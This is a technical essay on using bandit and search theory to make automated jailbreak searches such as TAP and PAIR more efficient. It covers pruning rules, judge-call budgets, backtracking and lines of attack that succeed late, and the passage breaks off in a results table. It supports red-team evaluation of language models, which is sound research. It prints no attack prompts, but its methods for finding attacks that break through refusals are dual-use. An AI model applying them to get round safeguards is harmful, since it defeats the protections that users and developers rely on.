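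Zhao and colleagues found that good alternatives can help with recognition too. They analysed Sequential Halving when any arm within ε of the best is acceptable. In one of their examples, m arms are good, the rest are clearly worse, and the necessary number of pulls is of order

(n / (m × ε²)) × log(1/δ)

Four good nodes among 40 would therefore need about a quarter as many scorings as one.

### A confidence rule for a beam

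A search could avoid fixing the number of scorings in advance and cut a node only when the evidence against it is strong enough. To do this, it needs limits on each node's true mean. For s independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average differs from the true mean by more than c with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2 × s × c²). Setting this equal to δ/n and solving for c gives

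c = √(ln(2n/δ) / (2s))

A node's upper limit is its average plus c, and its lower limit is its average minus c. Each node's true mean lies outside these limits with probability at most δ/n, so the probability that this happens for at least one of the n nodes is at most δ.

A search with beam width w then cuts a node only if the node's upper limit is below the lower limits of at least w other nodes. If all the limits hold, those other nodes have higher true means, so the node it cuts is not among the best w. Since all the limits hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the search has at least that probability of never cutting one of the best w nodes.

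*Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (Grover, Markov and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule and also its reverse. If a node's lower limit is above the upper limits of at least n − w others, the node is certain to be among the best w, and the search can keep it without scoring it again.

With 40 nodes and δ = 0.05, one scoring per node gives c = 1.92, almost twice the length of the scale, so the rule could never justify any of TAP's cuts. Even if ten nodes always scored 1 and the rest always scored 0, the rule could not remove any node until each had been scored 15 times. For two nodes 0.1 apart, the limits would typically separate after about 1,500 scorings of each.

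Many of these scorings are needed to allow for the worst possible noise. If the evaluator knows that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then c = 3.23σ/√s, and the limits of two nodes that are 1σ apart typically separate after about 42 scorings each. That is still seven times the six scorings in the earlier table. The rule needs more scorings because it protects all of the ten best nodes at once and works even when the gap is unknown. Ranking by average would be enough if the evaluator cared about only one node and knew how far ahead it was.

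The formula for c also assumes that the search checks the limits only once, after a number of scorings fixed beforehand. If it checks after every scoring, each check is another chance for an unlucky run of scores to eliminate a good node. *Any-time* limits, which *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) contrasts with Hoeffding's, are slightly wider and hold at all counts at once. A simple way to get a similar guarantee is to set a maximum number of checks and divide δ by it. With up to 100 checks, the earliest elimination then comes after 24 scorings per node instead of 15.

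The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* describes the classic method of this kind, Successive Elimination. It scores every remaining arm once per round and removes those whose averages fall outside an any-time interval around the highest. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (2024) shows that this method has a fixed, non-zero chance of never stopping. This could happen, for example, if the method removes the best arm through bad luck and leaves two equally good ones, which no amount of scoring can separate.

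A jailbreak search would run into this problem often. When most of the nodes hold similar refusals, their true means are nearly equal, and the rule would keep scoring them without cutting any. So the search needs a maximum number of scorings per node. When it reaches that maximum, it could keep all the undecided nodes and let the beam grow, or it could cut by average score and record that the evidence did not justify those cuts. With that record, an evaluator could at least see how much of a failed search depended on guesses.

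### Keeping a near-best node

The confidence rule protects every node in the top w, which is more than most searches need. The bandit problem closest to a beam is *best arm retention*. Its goal is to keep w of n arms so that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at least one of them has a true mean within ε of the best. Researchers established in 2025 that the smallest number of pulls that can guarantee this is of order

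((n − w) / ε²) × ln((n − w) / (n × δ))

Choosing w of the n arms at random keeps the best one with probability w/n, so it fails with probability (n − w)/n. If the evaluator accepts an error rate that high, no scoring is needed, so the formula falls to zero at δ = (n − w)/n, which is 75% for TAP's cut from 40 to 10. With w = 1, the problem becomes the usual one of finding a single near-best arm.

The table works this out for 40 nodes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

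| Nodes kept | Formula | Per node | Compared with keeping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,600 | 290 | 100% |
| 10 | 8,100 | 203 | 70% |
| 20 | 4,600 | 115 | 40% |

The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so the totals could be several times too high or too low. Only their ratios are informative, and even those are approximate. Keeping ten nodes instead of one saves only about 30% of the scorings. The search no longer has to order the best ten correctly, but it still has to establish that the 30 nodes it removes don't include the only good one. Keeping 20 saves more, though the next round then has twice as many nodes to develop and score.

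The normal model gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose the best node is exactly 0.1 ahead of 39 equal rivals and the search keeps the top ten. With the largest possible noise, a standard deviation of 0.5, each of the 40 nodes must be scored about 140 times for the best one to survive 95% of the time. That is about 5,600 scorings in total, the same order of magnitude as the formula's 8,100. If the standard deviation is only one point on TAP's scale, about seven scorings per node are enough, or 280 in total.

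With one scoring per node, the best node would survive the cut 32% of the time in the noisy case and 58% in the other. A random choice would keep it 25% of the time. Whether TAP needs seven scorings per node or 140 therefore depends mainly on the noise, which an evaluator can measure by scoring a few nodes repeatedly before the search. (The noise may also differ between nodes, in which case an equal number of scorings for each is wasteful.)

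### Dividing the risk among rounds

The 5% chance of losing the best node applies to one cut, and a full TAP search makes eight, counting the smaller one in round two. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances of each (the *union bound*), so the evaluator can keep the total risk to 5% by limiting each cut's risk to 0.05/8, or 0.625%. Unlike multiplying the survival chances, this does not require the cuts to be independent.

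The stricter requirement increases the number of scorings fairly modestly because δ appears inside a logarithm. For a cut from 40 to ten, the result of the retention formula rises 77%, from 8,100 to 14,400. To extend the same 5% to all the cuts in searches on 50 test requests, the evaluator would divide δ by 400, which would raise the result to 26,100, just over three times the original 8,100.

In the normal model with a gap of 1σ, the eight cuts need 11 scorings per node instead of six. Only rounds that end in a cut need repeated scoring, so a full search would take at most about 3,300 scorings, compared with TAP's 340. It would then keep a line with one good node per round at least 95% of the time, compared with about 3% when each node is scored once.

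An evaluator who doesn't know the number of rounds cannot divide δ equally among them. One of the methods Balagopalan and colleagues use allows an error probability of δ/(ℓ × (ℓ + 1)) in round ℓ. The rounds get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of δ, and the total stays below δ however many rounds there are. But later rounds get so little that the eighth cut would be allowed an error probability of only 0.07%, and it would need 46% more scorings under the retention formula than with equal shares. Since TAP sets a maximum depth in advance, equal shares are the better choice.

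The tolerance ε also has to be divided across all the rounds. If the scores measured what each line could eventually achieve, and each cut could leave the search with a line up to ε worse than the best one available, eight cuts could leave it 8ε worse. Keeping the total loss within 0.1 would then require an ε of 0.0125 per cut, which multiplies the number of scorings by 64 because the formula contains 1/ε². Dividing δ by eight less than doubled the number. An evaluator with limited compute can therefore secure a high probability of keeping a good line much more easily than a small difference between that line and the best.

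## Lines of attack that look weak before they succeed

A node's score measures only its current response, but pruning decisions should depend on the best response reachable from that node. Pruning would therefore still miss some attacks even if scoring were perfect. The bandit calculations so far leave out these misses because they assume that a node's true mean score shows how good its line of attack is.

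### Present score and future value

Suppose a search follows two lines of attack, each with one node per round. A score of 0 means a plain refusal, 1 means a successful attack, and the scores have no noise or bias.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late line | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

After round one, a search with a beam width of 1 keeps the steady line, which scores 0.4, and drops the late line, which scores 0.1, so it never finds the attack. Pruning after round two would also drop the late line, and after round three the two lines are tied. A wider beam helps only if it has room for the late line. If ten other lines score like the steady one, TAP's beam of ten drops the late line too.

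Scoring each node more often makes the search more likely to prune the late line. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the late line would be ahead by luck at the first cut 24% of the time. Averaging four scores would lower that to 8%.

Which line is better also depends on when the search ends. In a search of two rounds, the steady line finishes higher. An ideal ranking would therefore order nodes by their estimated chance of leading to a success in the remaining rounds. Jao and Lampinen's value probes are trained to make roughly this estimate, but they need scored conversations to train on. Without such an estimate, the evaluator has to decide how long to develop a line before judging it.

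Nobody appears to have measured how often lines of attack in jailbreak searches look weak before they succeed. Most of PAIR's successes against Vicuna-13B came at the first or second query, which suggests that such lines are rare against weak targets. They could be more common against resistant targets, where most quick attacks no longer work.

### Scores that settle instead of fluctuating

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a version of the bandit problem in which an arm's score changes as it is pulled. They applied it to choosing the settings for training a machine-learning model. Each arm is one combination of settings, each pull trains a model with those settings a little further, and the score is the model's current error. The error fluctuates during training but eventually settles, and the aim is to find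 the arm with the lowest final error.

Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that each arm's score approaches a limit as the arm is pulled more. A line of attack meets this assumption if each pull develops it by one more round and its score is the best it has received so far, because that score can never fall and cannot exceed the top of the scale. They also assume that work on one arm doesn't affect the others, which would be false if the attacker model used lessons from one line to develop another.

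Their method, Successive Halving, is the Sequential Halving schedule with one change: it compares the arms' latest values instead of their averages. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any arm can be from its final value after t or more pulls. If two arms' final values differ by Δ, their current values are certain to be in the right order once γ(t) is below Δ/2, because neither arm can be off by as much as half the gap. Number the arms from best to worst by final value, and let t_i be the number of pulls after which γ falls to half the gap between arm i and the best arm. The method is certain to return the best of n arms if its budget exceeds

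2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × the largest value of i × (1 + t_i), for i from 2 to n

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For the steady and late lines, the gap is 0.5, so both have to be within 0.25 of their final values. The late line is still 0.5 away after round three and reaches its final value in round four, so t is 4 and the formula gives 2 × 1 × 2 × 5 = 20 pulls. The formula is loose, since eight pulls would be enough, four for each line, but it shows how much the number of pulls needed depends on the speed of convergence. If the late line took 100 rounds to rise, the formula would give 404.

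The evaluator knows that each score must settle but, without knowing γ, can't tell how soon. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude from this that no method can ever rule out that a given arm is the best, or confirm that an arm is the best or even close to it. No number of low scores is therefore enough to justify dropping a node, whereas with noisy scores around a fixed mean, enough scorings would eventually justify dropping a weaker one.

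They do prove a weaker guarantee for any budget B. The arm that Successive Halving returns falls short of the best by at most 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × γ(t), where t is the number of pulls each arm gets before the first cut. With 40 lines, this bound is 12 × γ(t), so on a scale from 0 to 1 it is informative only if every line is within 1/12 of its final value by the first cut.

The method worked well in experiments. In one with 100 combinations of settings, it reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as dividing the training equally among them. Early results in training were evidently a good guide to later ones, but this doesn't show that early scores are equally informative about lines of attack.

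### The doubling trick

An evaluator who doesn't know how large a budget the search needs can start with a small one and double it after each failure. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that if a budget of B′ would have been enough, doubling uses at most 2B′, as long as each attempt continues from the work already done. If every attempt starts over, the total can approach 4B′.

With a budget of two pulls, the search compares the steady and late lines after one round and picks the steady one. With a budget of four, it compares them after two rounds and picks the steady one again. With a budget of eight, it develops both for four rounds and finds the attack. Running all three budgets in turn takes eight pulls if the search keeps its earlier nodes and 14 if it doesn't.

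To continue from its earlier work, the search has to store the nodes it discards. TAP deletes them, although storing text takes very little memory. Doubling the budget also requires a way to tell when the budget is large enough. A jailbreak search can stop when an attack works, but against a target with no weakness it would keep doubling until someone stopped it.

### Hedging between severe and lenient schedules

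Successive Halving also requires the evaluator to choose how many lines of attack to start with. On a fixed budget, starting with more lines leaves fewer rounds for each, so the best number depends on how early good lines stand out. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) proposed running several pruning schedules, from severe to lenient, and taking the best result.

Hyperband has two settings. R is the most development that any one arm can receive, and η determines the severity of the cuts, each of which keeps about one arm in η. The schedules are numbered s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the largest s for which η^s is no more than R. If there are S schedules, schedule s starts with

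⌈S × η^s / (s + 1)⌉ arms

and develops each by R/η^s steps before its first cut. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the same formula, though the worked example by Li and colleagues starts some of its middle schedules with fewer arms. With R = 9, close to TAP's depth of 10, and η = 3, the formula gives three schedules.

| Schedule | Lines at the start | First cut | Second cut | Queries |
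|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (s = 2) | 9 | after round 1, keeps 3 | after round 3, keeps 1 | 21 |
| Middle (s = 1) | 5 | after round 3, keeps 1 | none | 21 |
| Lenient (s = 0) | 3 | none | none | 27 |

The query counts assume that each line uses one query per round and that surviving lines continue from where they stopped. The lenient schedule never prunes a line, so it works like PAIR with fewer, longer chains.

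Suppose that one line in nine leads to a working attack. In the early case, these successful lines have the highest scores from round one. In the late case, they have the same scores as the late line, and all the others have the same scores as the steady line. The next table shows what the hedge gains and loses by giving the chance of finding an attack with 63 to 69 queries.

| Plan | Early case | Late case |
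|---|---|---|
| Severe schedule, three times | 96% | almost 0% |
| Seven lines, never cut | 56% | 56% |
| All three schedules, once each | 86% | 38% |

Hyperband is never the best plan here, but it does fairly well in the early case and doesn't fail completely in the late one. Most of its 38% comes from the three lines in the lenient schedule. The rest comes from the middle schedule, which picks at random among five lines tied at 0.5.

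Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs a budget only logarithmic factors larger than the one Successive Halving needs with the right number of arms. Hyperband is also at most a constant factor slower than running random arms to completion, as *DEHB* (2021) notes, because one of Hyperband's schedules does that.

In an experiment on training a small image classifier, the second most severe of five pruning schedules did best on average over 70 trials, and Hyperband did almost as well. But on two harder image datasets, using only the most severe schedule worked far better than every other method, including Hyperband. Early results on those datasets were so informative that the lenient schedules wasted compute. An evaluator could find out which case applies to jailbreaks by developing a few dozen lines of attack to full depth without pruning and checking how well their early scores predict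 which ones succeed.

### Lines that improve as the search develops them

If the evaluator knows something about how scores rise, the search can judge lines of attack by where their scores are heading. In a *rising bandit*, the mean score of an arm (here, a line of attack) goes up each time the method pulls it. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro et al., 2023) assumes diminishing returns, so that each pull raises an arm's mean score by no more than the pull before. An arm's final mean score must then lie between its current level and the level it would reach if it kept rising at its current rate.

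Their optimistic method pulls the arm that could reach the highest final score, with an allowance for noise. They tested it on choosing between models still learning to classify film reviews, where one model led at small budgets and another overtook it later. The optimistic method chose correctly at nine of 11 budgets, against three for ordinary Successive Rejects, although each budget had only one run. It is sensitive to noise because it extrapolates from small differences between noisy scores. In a simulation with five arms and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, it was wrong 80% of the time, no better than guessing.

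Diminishing returns don't remove the need for a large budget. Suppose the improvement from an arm's nth pull is at most proportional to 1/n^β, for some β above 1. Mussi and colleagues prove that some problems defeat every method, even without noise, unless the budget is at least the sum of

(1 / (8 × Δ_i))^(1/(β − 1))

over all the arms except the best, where Δ_i is arm i's gap in final score. The method has to develop each losing arm until its remaining growth could no longer close the gap. When β is 2, halving the gaps doubles this minimum. When β is 1.5, so that improvement tails off more slowly, halving them quadruples it.

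Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, measure the total score collected over the whole run. In the worst case, a method that makes random choices can guarantee only about 1/√k of what the best of k arms would have earned alone, and a method without randomness only about 1/k. For 40 arms, ignoring constants, that is about a sixth and a fortieth. In the hard cases, most arms rise at first and then flatten, but one keeps rising, and a method has to develop each arm for a long time before it can tell which kind it is.

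Blum and colleagues also describe a rule for abandoning an arm. The method starts with a random arm and keeps pulling it as long as its score is at least m × (t/τ)^α, where t is the number of pulls so far, τ is the planned length of the run and m is the target final score. With α = 1, the threshold rises in a straight line, and an arm with diminishing returns that will reach m never falls below it. If good arms tend to rise quickly at first, a smaller α drops the bad ones sooner. The paper shows how to choose α from the complete curves of earlier runs, which an evaluator could collect by running some searches without pruning.

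Both approaches fail on the late line because its improvements grow from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5. After two rounds, assuming diminishing returns puts its highest possible score by round four at 0.4, while the steady line already has 0.45. The threshold rule requires 0.25 in round one, based on a goal of 1 in round four, so it abandons the late line at 0.1. Jailbreak scores may often follow this pattern, since a target can refuse every version of an attack until one succeeds.

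Mussi and colleagues prove that no method can handle such late improvement in general. In their example, one arm always has a mean of 0.75. Another has a mean of 0.5 on every pull in one version of the problem, but in a second version its mean jumps to 1 on the last pull the budget allows. A method can't tell the two versions apart unless it spends its whole budget on that arm, and even then only the last noisy score comes from a different mean. They calculate that every method makes the wrong choice at least 22% of the time in one version or the other, however large the budget is.

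### Looking for the highest single score

The best-arm methods in the previous section compare arms by their means, but a red team needs only one successful attack. In *extreme bandit* problems, the aim is to find the highest single result. Carpentier and Valko (2026) study these problems in *Extreme bandits*, which first appeared in 2014. They measure a method by how far its highest result falls short of what it would have found by always sampling the arm with the heaviest tail, meaning the one most likely to produce very large values. They point out that such arms often have low means, so ordinary bandit methods tend to sample them too little.

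For example, suppose a search has two branches scored on TAP's ten-point scale. Each new child of branch A is equally likely to score 5, 6 or 7. Branch B's children score lower on average, but their scores vary much more.

| Score | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A (mean 6) | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Branch B (mean 3.25) | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |

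Branch A never produces a working attack. Branch B has a 40% chance of producing at least one within ten children and a 64% chance within 20. Yet a comparison of one child from each branch favours branch A 80% of the time and ties 5% of the time. Comparing averages over ten children almost always favours branch A.

Ranking the branches by their best child so far would be fairer to branch B, but finding a child that shows B's promise takes luck. In a third of samples of five children from B, every child scores 1 or 4. More generally, a sample with no extreme results reveals little about how often they occur unless the method assumes something about the shape of the distribution. Carpentier and Valko assume that the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x once x is large. Their method, ExtremeHunter, uses the high values observed so far to estimate how likely even higher ones are.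 It also needs a limit on how far each arm departs from this pattern, which cannot be learned from the data. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) instead compares the tails of pairs of arms and needs much weaker assumptions.

A power-law tail cannot describe scores that stop at 10. It may be simpler to score each child 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. The branch with the highest mean is then the one most likely to produce a success, so choosing a branch becomes an ordinary bandit problem, though each query provides very little information. A branch that succeeds 5% of the time needs 59 children to have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The judge's partial scores could identify such a branch sooner, but only if they predict success.

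### Backtracking and complete beam search

A search can go back to the nodes it discarded instead of trying to predict which ones will matter. Zhou and Hansen (2005), in *Beam-Stack Search*, call ordinary beam search *incomplete* because it can fail to find a solution that exists. Researchers have made beam search complete in several ways.

The simplest way to find attacks that pruning would discard is to repeat the search with weaker pruning each time, until the last run has none. Zhou and Hansen attribute this approach, called iterative weakening, to a 1998 paper by Zhang. On a finite tree, only the last run is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. Without pruning, a search that works through the tree layer by layer needs memory that grows exponentially with depth. For TAP's tree, the last run would take the full 1,398,100 queries.

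A wider beam does not always give a better result than a narrower one. *Beam Search* (2022) gives an example in which increasing the width from 1 to 2 makes the result worse. This can happen when the wider beam keeps a second node whose children score well and push out the child that would have led to the solution. An evaluator who widens the beam should therefore keep the results from the narrower runs, which may include attacks that the wider run misses.

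Zhou and Hansen's method, beam-stack search, begins as an ordinary beam search but records the range of scores it has kept at each layer of the tree. When it can go no further, it returns to the deepest layer where it discarded nodes, expands the same parent nodes again and keeps the nodes in the next range of scores. On a finite tree, it eventually finds the best solution. It stores only d × w nodes, where d is the depth and w the beam width, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with depth, as in an exhaustive search.

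This method backtracks to the deepest layer first, so it is slow to correct an early mistake. With a width of 1, four children per node and ten rounds, a search that chose the wrong node in round one could go through all 349,525 nodes in that node's subtree before trying another first-round node. This could happen with the late line, which a beam of width 1 prunes at the first cut.

### Limited discrepancy search

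*Limited Discrepancy Search* (Harvey and Ginsberg, 1995) describes a method that returns to early decisions much sooner. It first follows the top-ranked child at every step. If that fails, it tries every path that departs from the ranking once (one *discrepancy*), then every path with at most two discrepancies, and so on. The late line is only one discrepancy away from the steady one, so the method finds it in the second stage.

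The next table gives the number of queries needed to search a tree with four children per node over ten rounds. Choosing any child other than the top-ranked one counts as a discrepancy. The search must send all four children to the target before it can rank them, and it stores every response to avoid repeating queries.

| Discrepancies allowed | Nodes developed | Queries (at most) |
|---|---|---|
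| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 145 | 580 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 6,895 | 27,580 |
| 10 (the whole tree) | 349,525 | 1,398,100 |

On a finite tree, the method is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, and to stop if none does, only if it runs through the last stage. Harvey and Ginsberg think that only the first few stages matter in practice. The original version repeats its earlier paths at every stage. Korf (1996), in *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search*, removed most of this repetition. Searching a complete tree with b children per node then generates about b/(b − 1) times as many nodes as a plain exhaustive search, or a third more when b is 4.

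The method's advantage depends on how good the ranking is. Harvey and Ginsberg calculated its performance on a tree with 30 two-way choices, where about one endpoint in a thousand is a solution. When the ranking was right seven times out of eight at choices where only one branch led to a solution, the method had an 80% chance of success after 11 paths, whereas random paths needed 1,300. When the ranking was no better than chance, the method did slightly worse than random paths. Korf found a number puzzle on which it did worse than exhaustive search in the usual order, and suggests that it spreads its effort too thinly by making only one attempt at each part of the tree. With an unreliable judge, restarting the search could therefore use queries better than departing from the judge's ranking one step at a time.

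Walsh (1997), in *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search*, argues that rankings are more likely to be wrong near the top of the tree than near the bottom, and prioritizes correcting early choices. Harvey and Ginsberg make the same observation. In the problems they studied, each decision leaves a smaller, easier problem to judge. Jailbreak attempts may not become easier to judge in this way.

Furcy and Koenig (2005), in *Limited Discrepancy Beam Search*, combine beam search with discrepancies and report that the combination is complete and solves more problems than beam search alone. *A Generic Complete Anytime Beam Search for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) also uses discrepancies, limiting their total number on a path and raising the limit over time to widen the search.

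TAP could use a similar method by dividing each round's 40 candidates into four groups of ten by rank. An ordinary run develops only the top group. To allow one discrepancy, the search would return to a cut, develop one of the groups discarded there, and then follow the ranking as usual for the remaining rounds. Doing this for every discarded group would take at most about 4,000 queries, 12 times as many as the original search, and would develop all 216 nodes that the first run cut with rounds still to go.

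### Why generated text weakens the guarantees

All these guarantees apply to a tree with a fixed, finite set of children at each node. In a jailbreak search, the attacker model samples a few children from an enormous number of possible ones, so even complete backtracking covers only the children the model sampled.

Beam-stack search also relies on getting the same children when it expands a node again. An attacker model that samples its output will usually generate different children, so the search may never see a discarded node again. Storing discarded nodes solves this. Classical methods don't store them because memory was their main constraint, but a jailbreak search has few nodes to store and is limited mainly by the number of queries.

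The proofs also hold only if the search recognises every solution it reaches. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single query misses it 70% of the time, and three queries still miss it 34% of the time. A search that visits every node once may therefore miss a working attack even without pruning. Repeating queries reduces that risk, but querying each node three times triples the number of queries needed to cover the tree.

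## Spending the budget unevenly

Scoring every node the same number of times wastes most of the repeated scores. If the tenth-best node scores 6, a node that scores 1 will almost certainly be pruned however many times the judge scores it. A search can use the same budget better by repeating scores only for nodes where another score might change whether they are kept.

### Re-scoring near the cut

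Suppose a round produces 40 nodes and the search keeps ten. After one scoring, the eight nodes ranked 7th to 14th are near the cut. Scoring all 40 nodes four times takes 160 judge calls. Scoring all 40 once and those eight three more times takes 40 + 8 × 3 = 64 calls, 60% fewer. Over a full TAP search with eight cuts, this takes at most 532 judge calls, compared with 1,360 for scoring every response four times.

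How well this works depends on whether noise can move any of the other 32 nodes across the cut. The table gives the chance that a good node survives the cut if it is 1σ ahead of its rivals and all the noise comes from the judge. In the first row, six nodes are too far above the cut and 26 too far below it for noise to move them across, so the good node competes with seven equal rivals for the last four places. In the second row, all 39 rivals are equal.

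| Other nodes | All scored once (40 calls) | Eight re-scored (64 calls) | All scored four times (160 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 far from the cut | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| All equally close | 62% | 71% | 90% |

In the first row, the 64 calls do as well as the 160. In the second row, the first score puts the good node below 14th place 28% of the time, and in those cases it isn't re-scored. Spreading the 64 calls evenly over all the nodes would do about as well.

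"Near" is therefore better defined by score than by rank, for example as within two noise standard deviations of the cutoff. This selects a few nodes when the scores are well spread and nearly all of them when most responses are refusals, so the search still needs a cap on calls. An evaluator with a value probe, which takes almost no compute to run, could use it for the first ranking and use the judge only for the doubtful nodes.

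Bandit methods for choosing the best k of n arms allocate the budget one pull at a time. *The Simulator* (2017) describes LUCB++, which splits the arms into the current top k and the rest and puts confidence limits around every average. It pulls the top-k arm with the lowest lower limit and the outside arm with the highest upper limit, updates the limits, and repeats until that lower limit is above that upper limit. Each kept arm has to be distinguished from more arms than each rejected one, so in the worst case the kept arms need more pulls, in proportion to log(n − k) compared with log(k) for the rest. When keeping ten nodes out of 40, that is about 1.5 times as many.

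*Practical Algorithms for Best-K Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017) pulls only one of the two arms each time and favours the one with fewer pulls. If one has had three pulls and the other nine, it chooses the first with 75% probability.

### Noisier nodes and cheaper judges

Noise probably also differs between nodes, with flat refusals getting steadier scores than partial or evasive answers. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) adapts Sequential Halving to this situation. It still removes half the arms in each round, but it always gives the next pull to the arm with the largest σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the arm's scores and N its number of pulls so far in the round. Each arm's share of the pulls is then proportional to its variance, so all the averages end up equally precise.

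Suppose 30 of the 40 nodes hold refusals whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the other ten hold borderline responses with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a budget of 160 scorings, scoring each node four times would give a standard error of 0.25 for each refusal and 0.75 for each borderline response. Dividing the budget in proportion to variance instead gives each refusal 1.3 scorings on average and each borderline response 12, for a standard error of 0.43 on every node. Scoring every node equally often would take 480 scorings to measure the borderline responses that precisely.

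For n arms, a budget of T pulls and a smallest gap of Δ, Lalitha and colleagues prove that

P(error) ≤ 2 log₂(n) × exp(−T × Δ² / (4 × log₂(n) × the sum of all the σ²))

The bound depends on the total variance, so a few noisy arms do little harm.

The evaluator doesn't know the variances in advance, and two identical scores can make a noisy node appear to have no noise. A second version of the method therefore starts each round by pulling every arm 4 × ln(1/δ) + 1 times, where δ is the accepted chance of underestimating a variance. At δ = 0.05, this is 13 pulls per arm, or 520 for 40 nodes, before the method can adapt. In a simulation with 64 arms, the version that knew the variances made the fewest errors at every budget. The version that estimated them did worse than a rival method at small budgets and better at large ones. For a jailbreak search, it may be more practical to measure the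 noise of refusals and borderline responses in a pilot run and apply those figures to every node of the same type.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, used the same rule to allocate judge calls. They had two small models rate 1,000 ordinary responses 30 times on each of four qualities, then simulated a judge by drawing from those ratings. They report that the rule needs about half as many calls as equal sharing for the same worst-case error. In four of their eight comparisons, the worst error was smaller with 50,000 calls under the rule than with 100,000 calls shared equally, but in the other four it was 6% to 22% larger. The rule also needed about 20 warm-up calls per response. In one test with roughly half that number, its advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

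This rule is meant to measure every score equally well, so it spends many calls on noisy nodes that are far from the cut. For future work, Saha and colleagues suggest choosing items near decision boundaries. A beam search could combine the two ideas by giving each extra call to the node with the largest σ²/N among those near the cut.

If several judges are available, the search also has to choose between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* that one judge per response is enough, the one with the lowest product of variance and budget used per call. Suppose a large judge uses 10 units of budget per call and has a variance of 0.2, while a small one uses 1 unit and has a variance of 1. Ten calls to the small judge use the same budget as one call to the large judge, but their average has a variance of 0.1, half that of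 the large judge.

This result assumes that every judge is unbiased, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. A judge that gives almost every response a 1 has near-zero variance, so the rule would select it even if it missed nearly every jailbreak. An evaluator would need to check each judge against human labels before using the rule.

### Starting from a prior guess

Evaluators often know which lines of attack worked on earlier models. Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, build this kind of knowledge into Successive Halving, again for choosing the settings of a machine-learning model. The user predicts a final score ν for each arm and gives a standard deviation σ₀ for how far off the predictions might be. After each round, a statistical model extrapolates every arm's results to the end of training,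 and the method drops the worse half. It stops early once the budget it has used exceeds, for every remaining rival j,

(4 × R × Σ / Δ²) × [ln(2R × (n/2 − 1) / δ) − (ν_leader − ν_j) × Δ / (2σ₀²)]

Here R is the number of rounds, Σ is the variance of the extrapolated scores, and Δ is the estimated gap between the leading arm and arm j, with a minimum set by the user's tolerance.

The last term is the effect of the prior. With 40 arms, six rounds and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 8.4. If σ₀ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, a user's prediction that the leader would be 0.3 ahead makes the last term 3 and reduces the necessary budget by 36%. Predicting that the leader would be 0.3 behind increases the budget by the same percentage.

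An accurate ranking reduced the budget by almost 80% in a simulation with 256 arms, with little loss of quality, and by about 35% on records of real training runs. When Hennig and colleagues tested a prior that ranked the arms in reverse order, the method used about as much budget as ordinary halving and found arms that were about as good. They conclude that a misleading prior cannot make the method worse than ordinary halving.

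Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. With the stopping rule in Hyperband, the share of runs that found a near-best arm was similar for the other priors but dropped to about 12% with the reversed one. The method never spends more than its original budget, so if the formula requires more, the search ends without the guarantee. The formula also compares each arm with the current leader, which may not be the best arm. If a wrong prior favours a mediocre leader, the formula's last term makes the search stop sooner.

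In red teaming, a prior is especially likely to be wrong after a developer has fixed the attacks that used to work. A larger σ₀ reduces the harm from a wrong prior, but it also saves less compute.

### Spending less on near-duplicates

The children of a node are sometimes so alike that developing all of them adds little. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, reduce this repetition in searches for answers to reasoning problems. In their pilot study, most continuations from the same point had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Similar siblings also tended to have similar descendants, so some of the repetition is predictable before the search generates it.

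Their method works on top of an existing tree search. When a node has four children, it represents each child as a vector taken from the language model's internal activations. The node's uncertainty is the average, over the six pairs of children, of

1 − the cosine similarity of the two vectors

This is close to 0 if the children are near-paraphrases and larger if they differ. The method then rescales the uncertainties of all nodes in the round so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

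If a node's uncertainty is below 0.5, the method keeps only its two highest-scoring children and gives each of them two children in the next round. Otherwise, all four children remain candidates, and any that the search selects gets the usual four children of its own. A low-uncertainty node has at most four grandchildren instead of 16. Uncertainty affects only how many children the method develops, and the ordinary scores still rank them.

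The table gives some of the results. Monte Carlo tree search, in the last row, repeatedly returns to promising nodes instead of advancing one layer at a time.

| Search | Task | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 3,120 → 2,580 | 89.2% → 88.0% |
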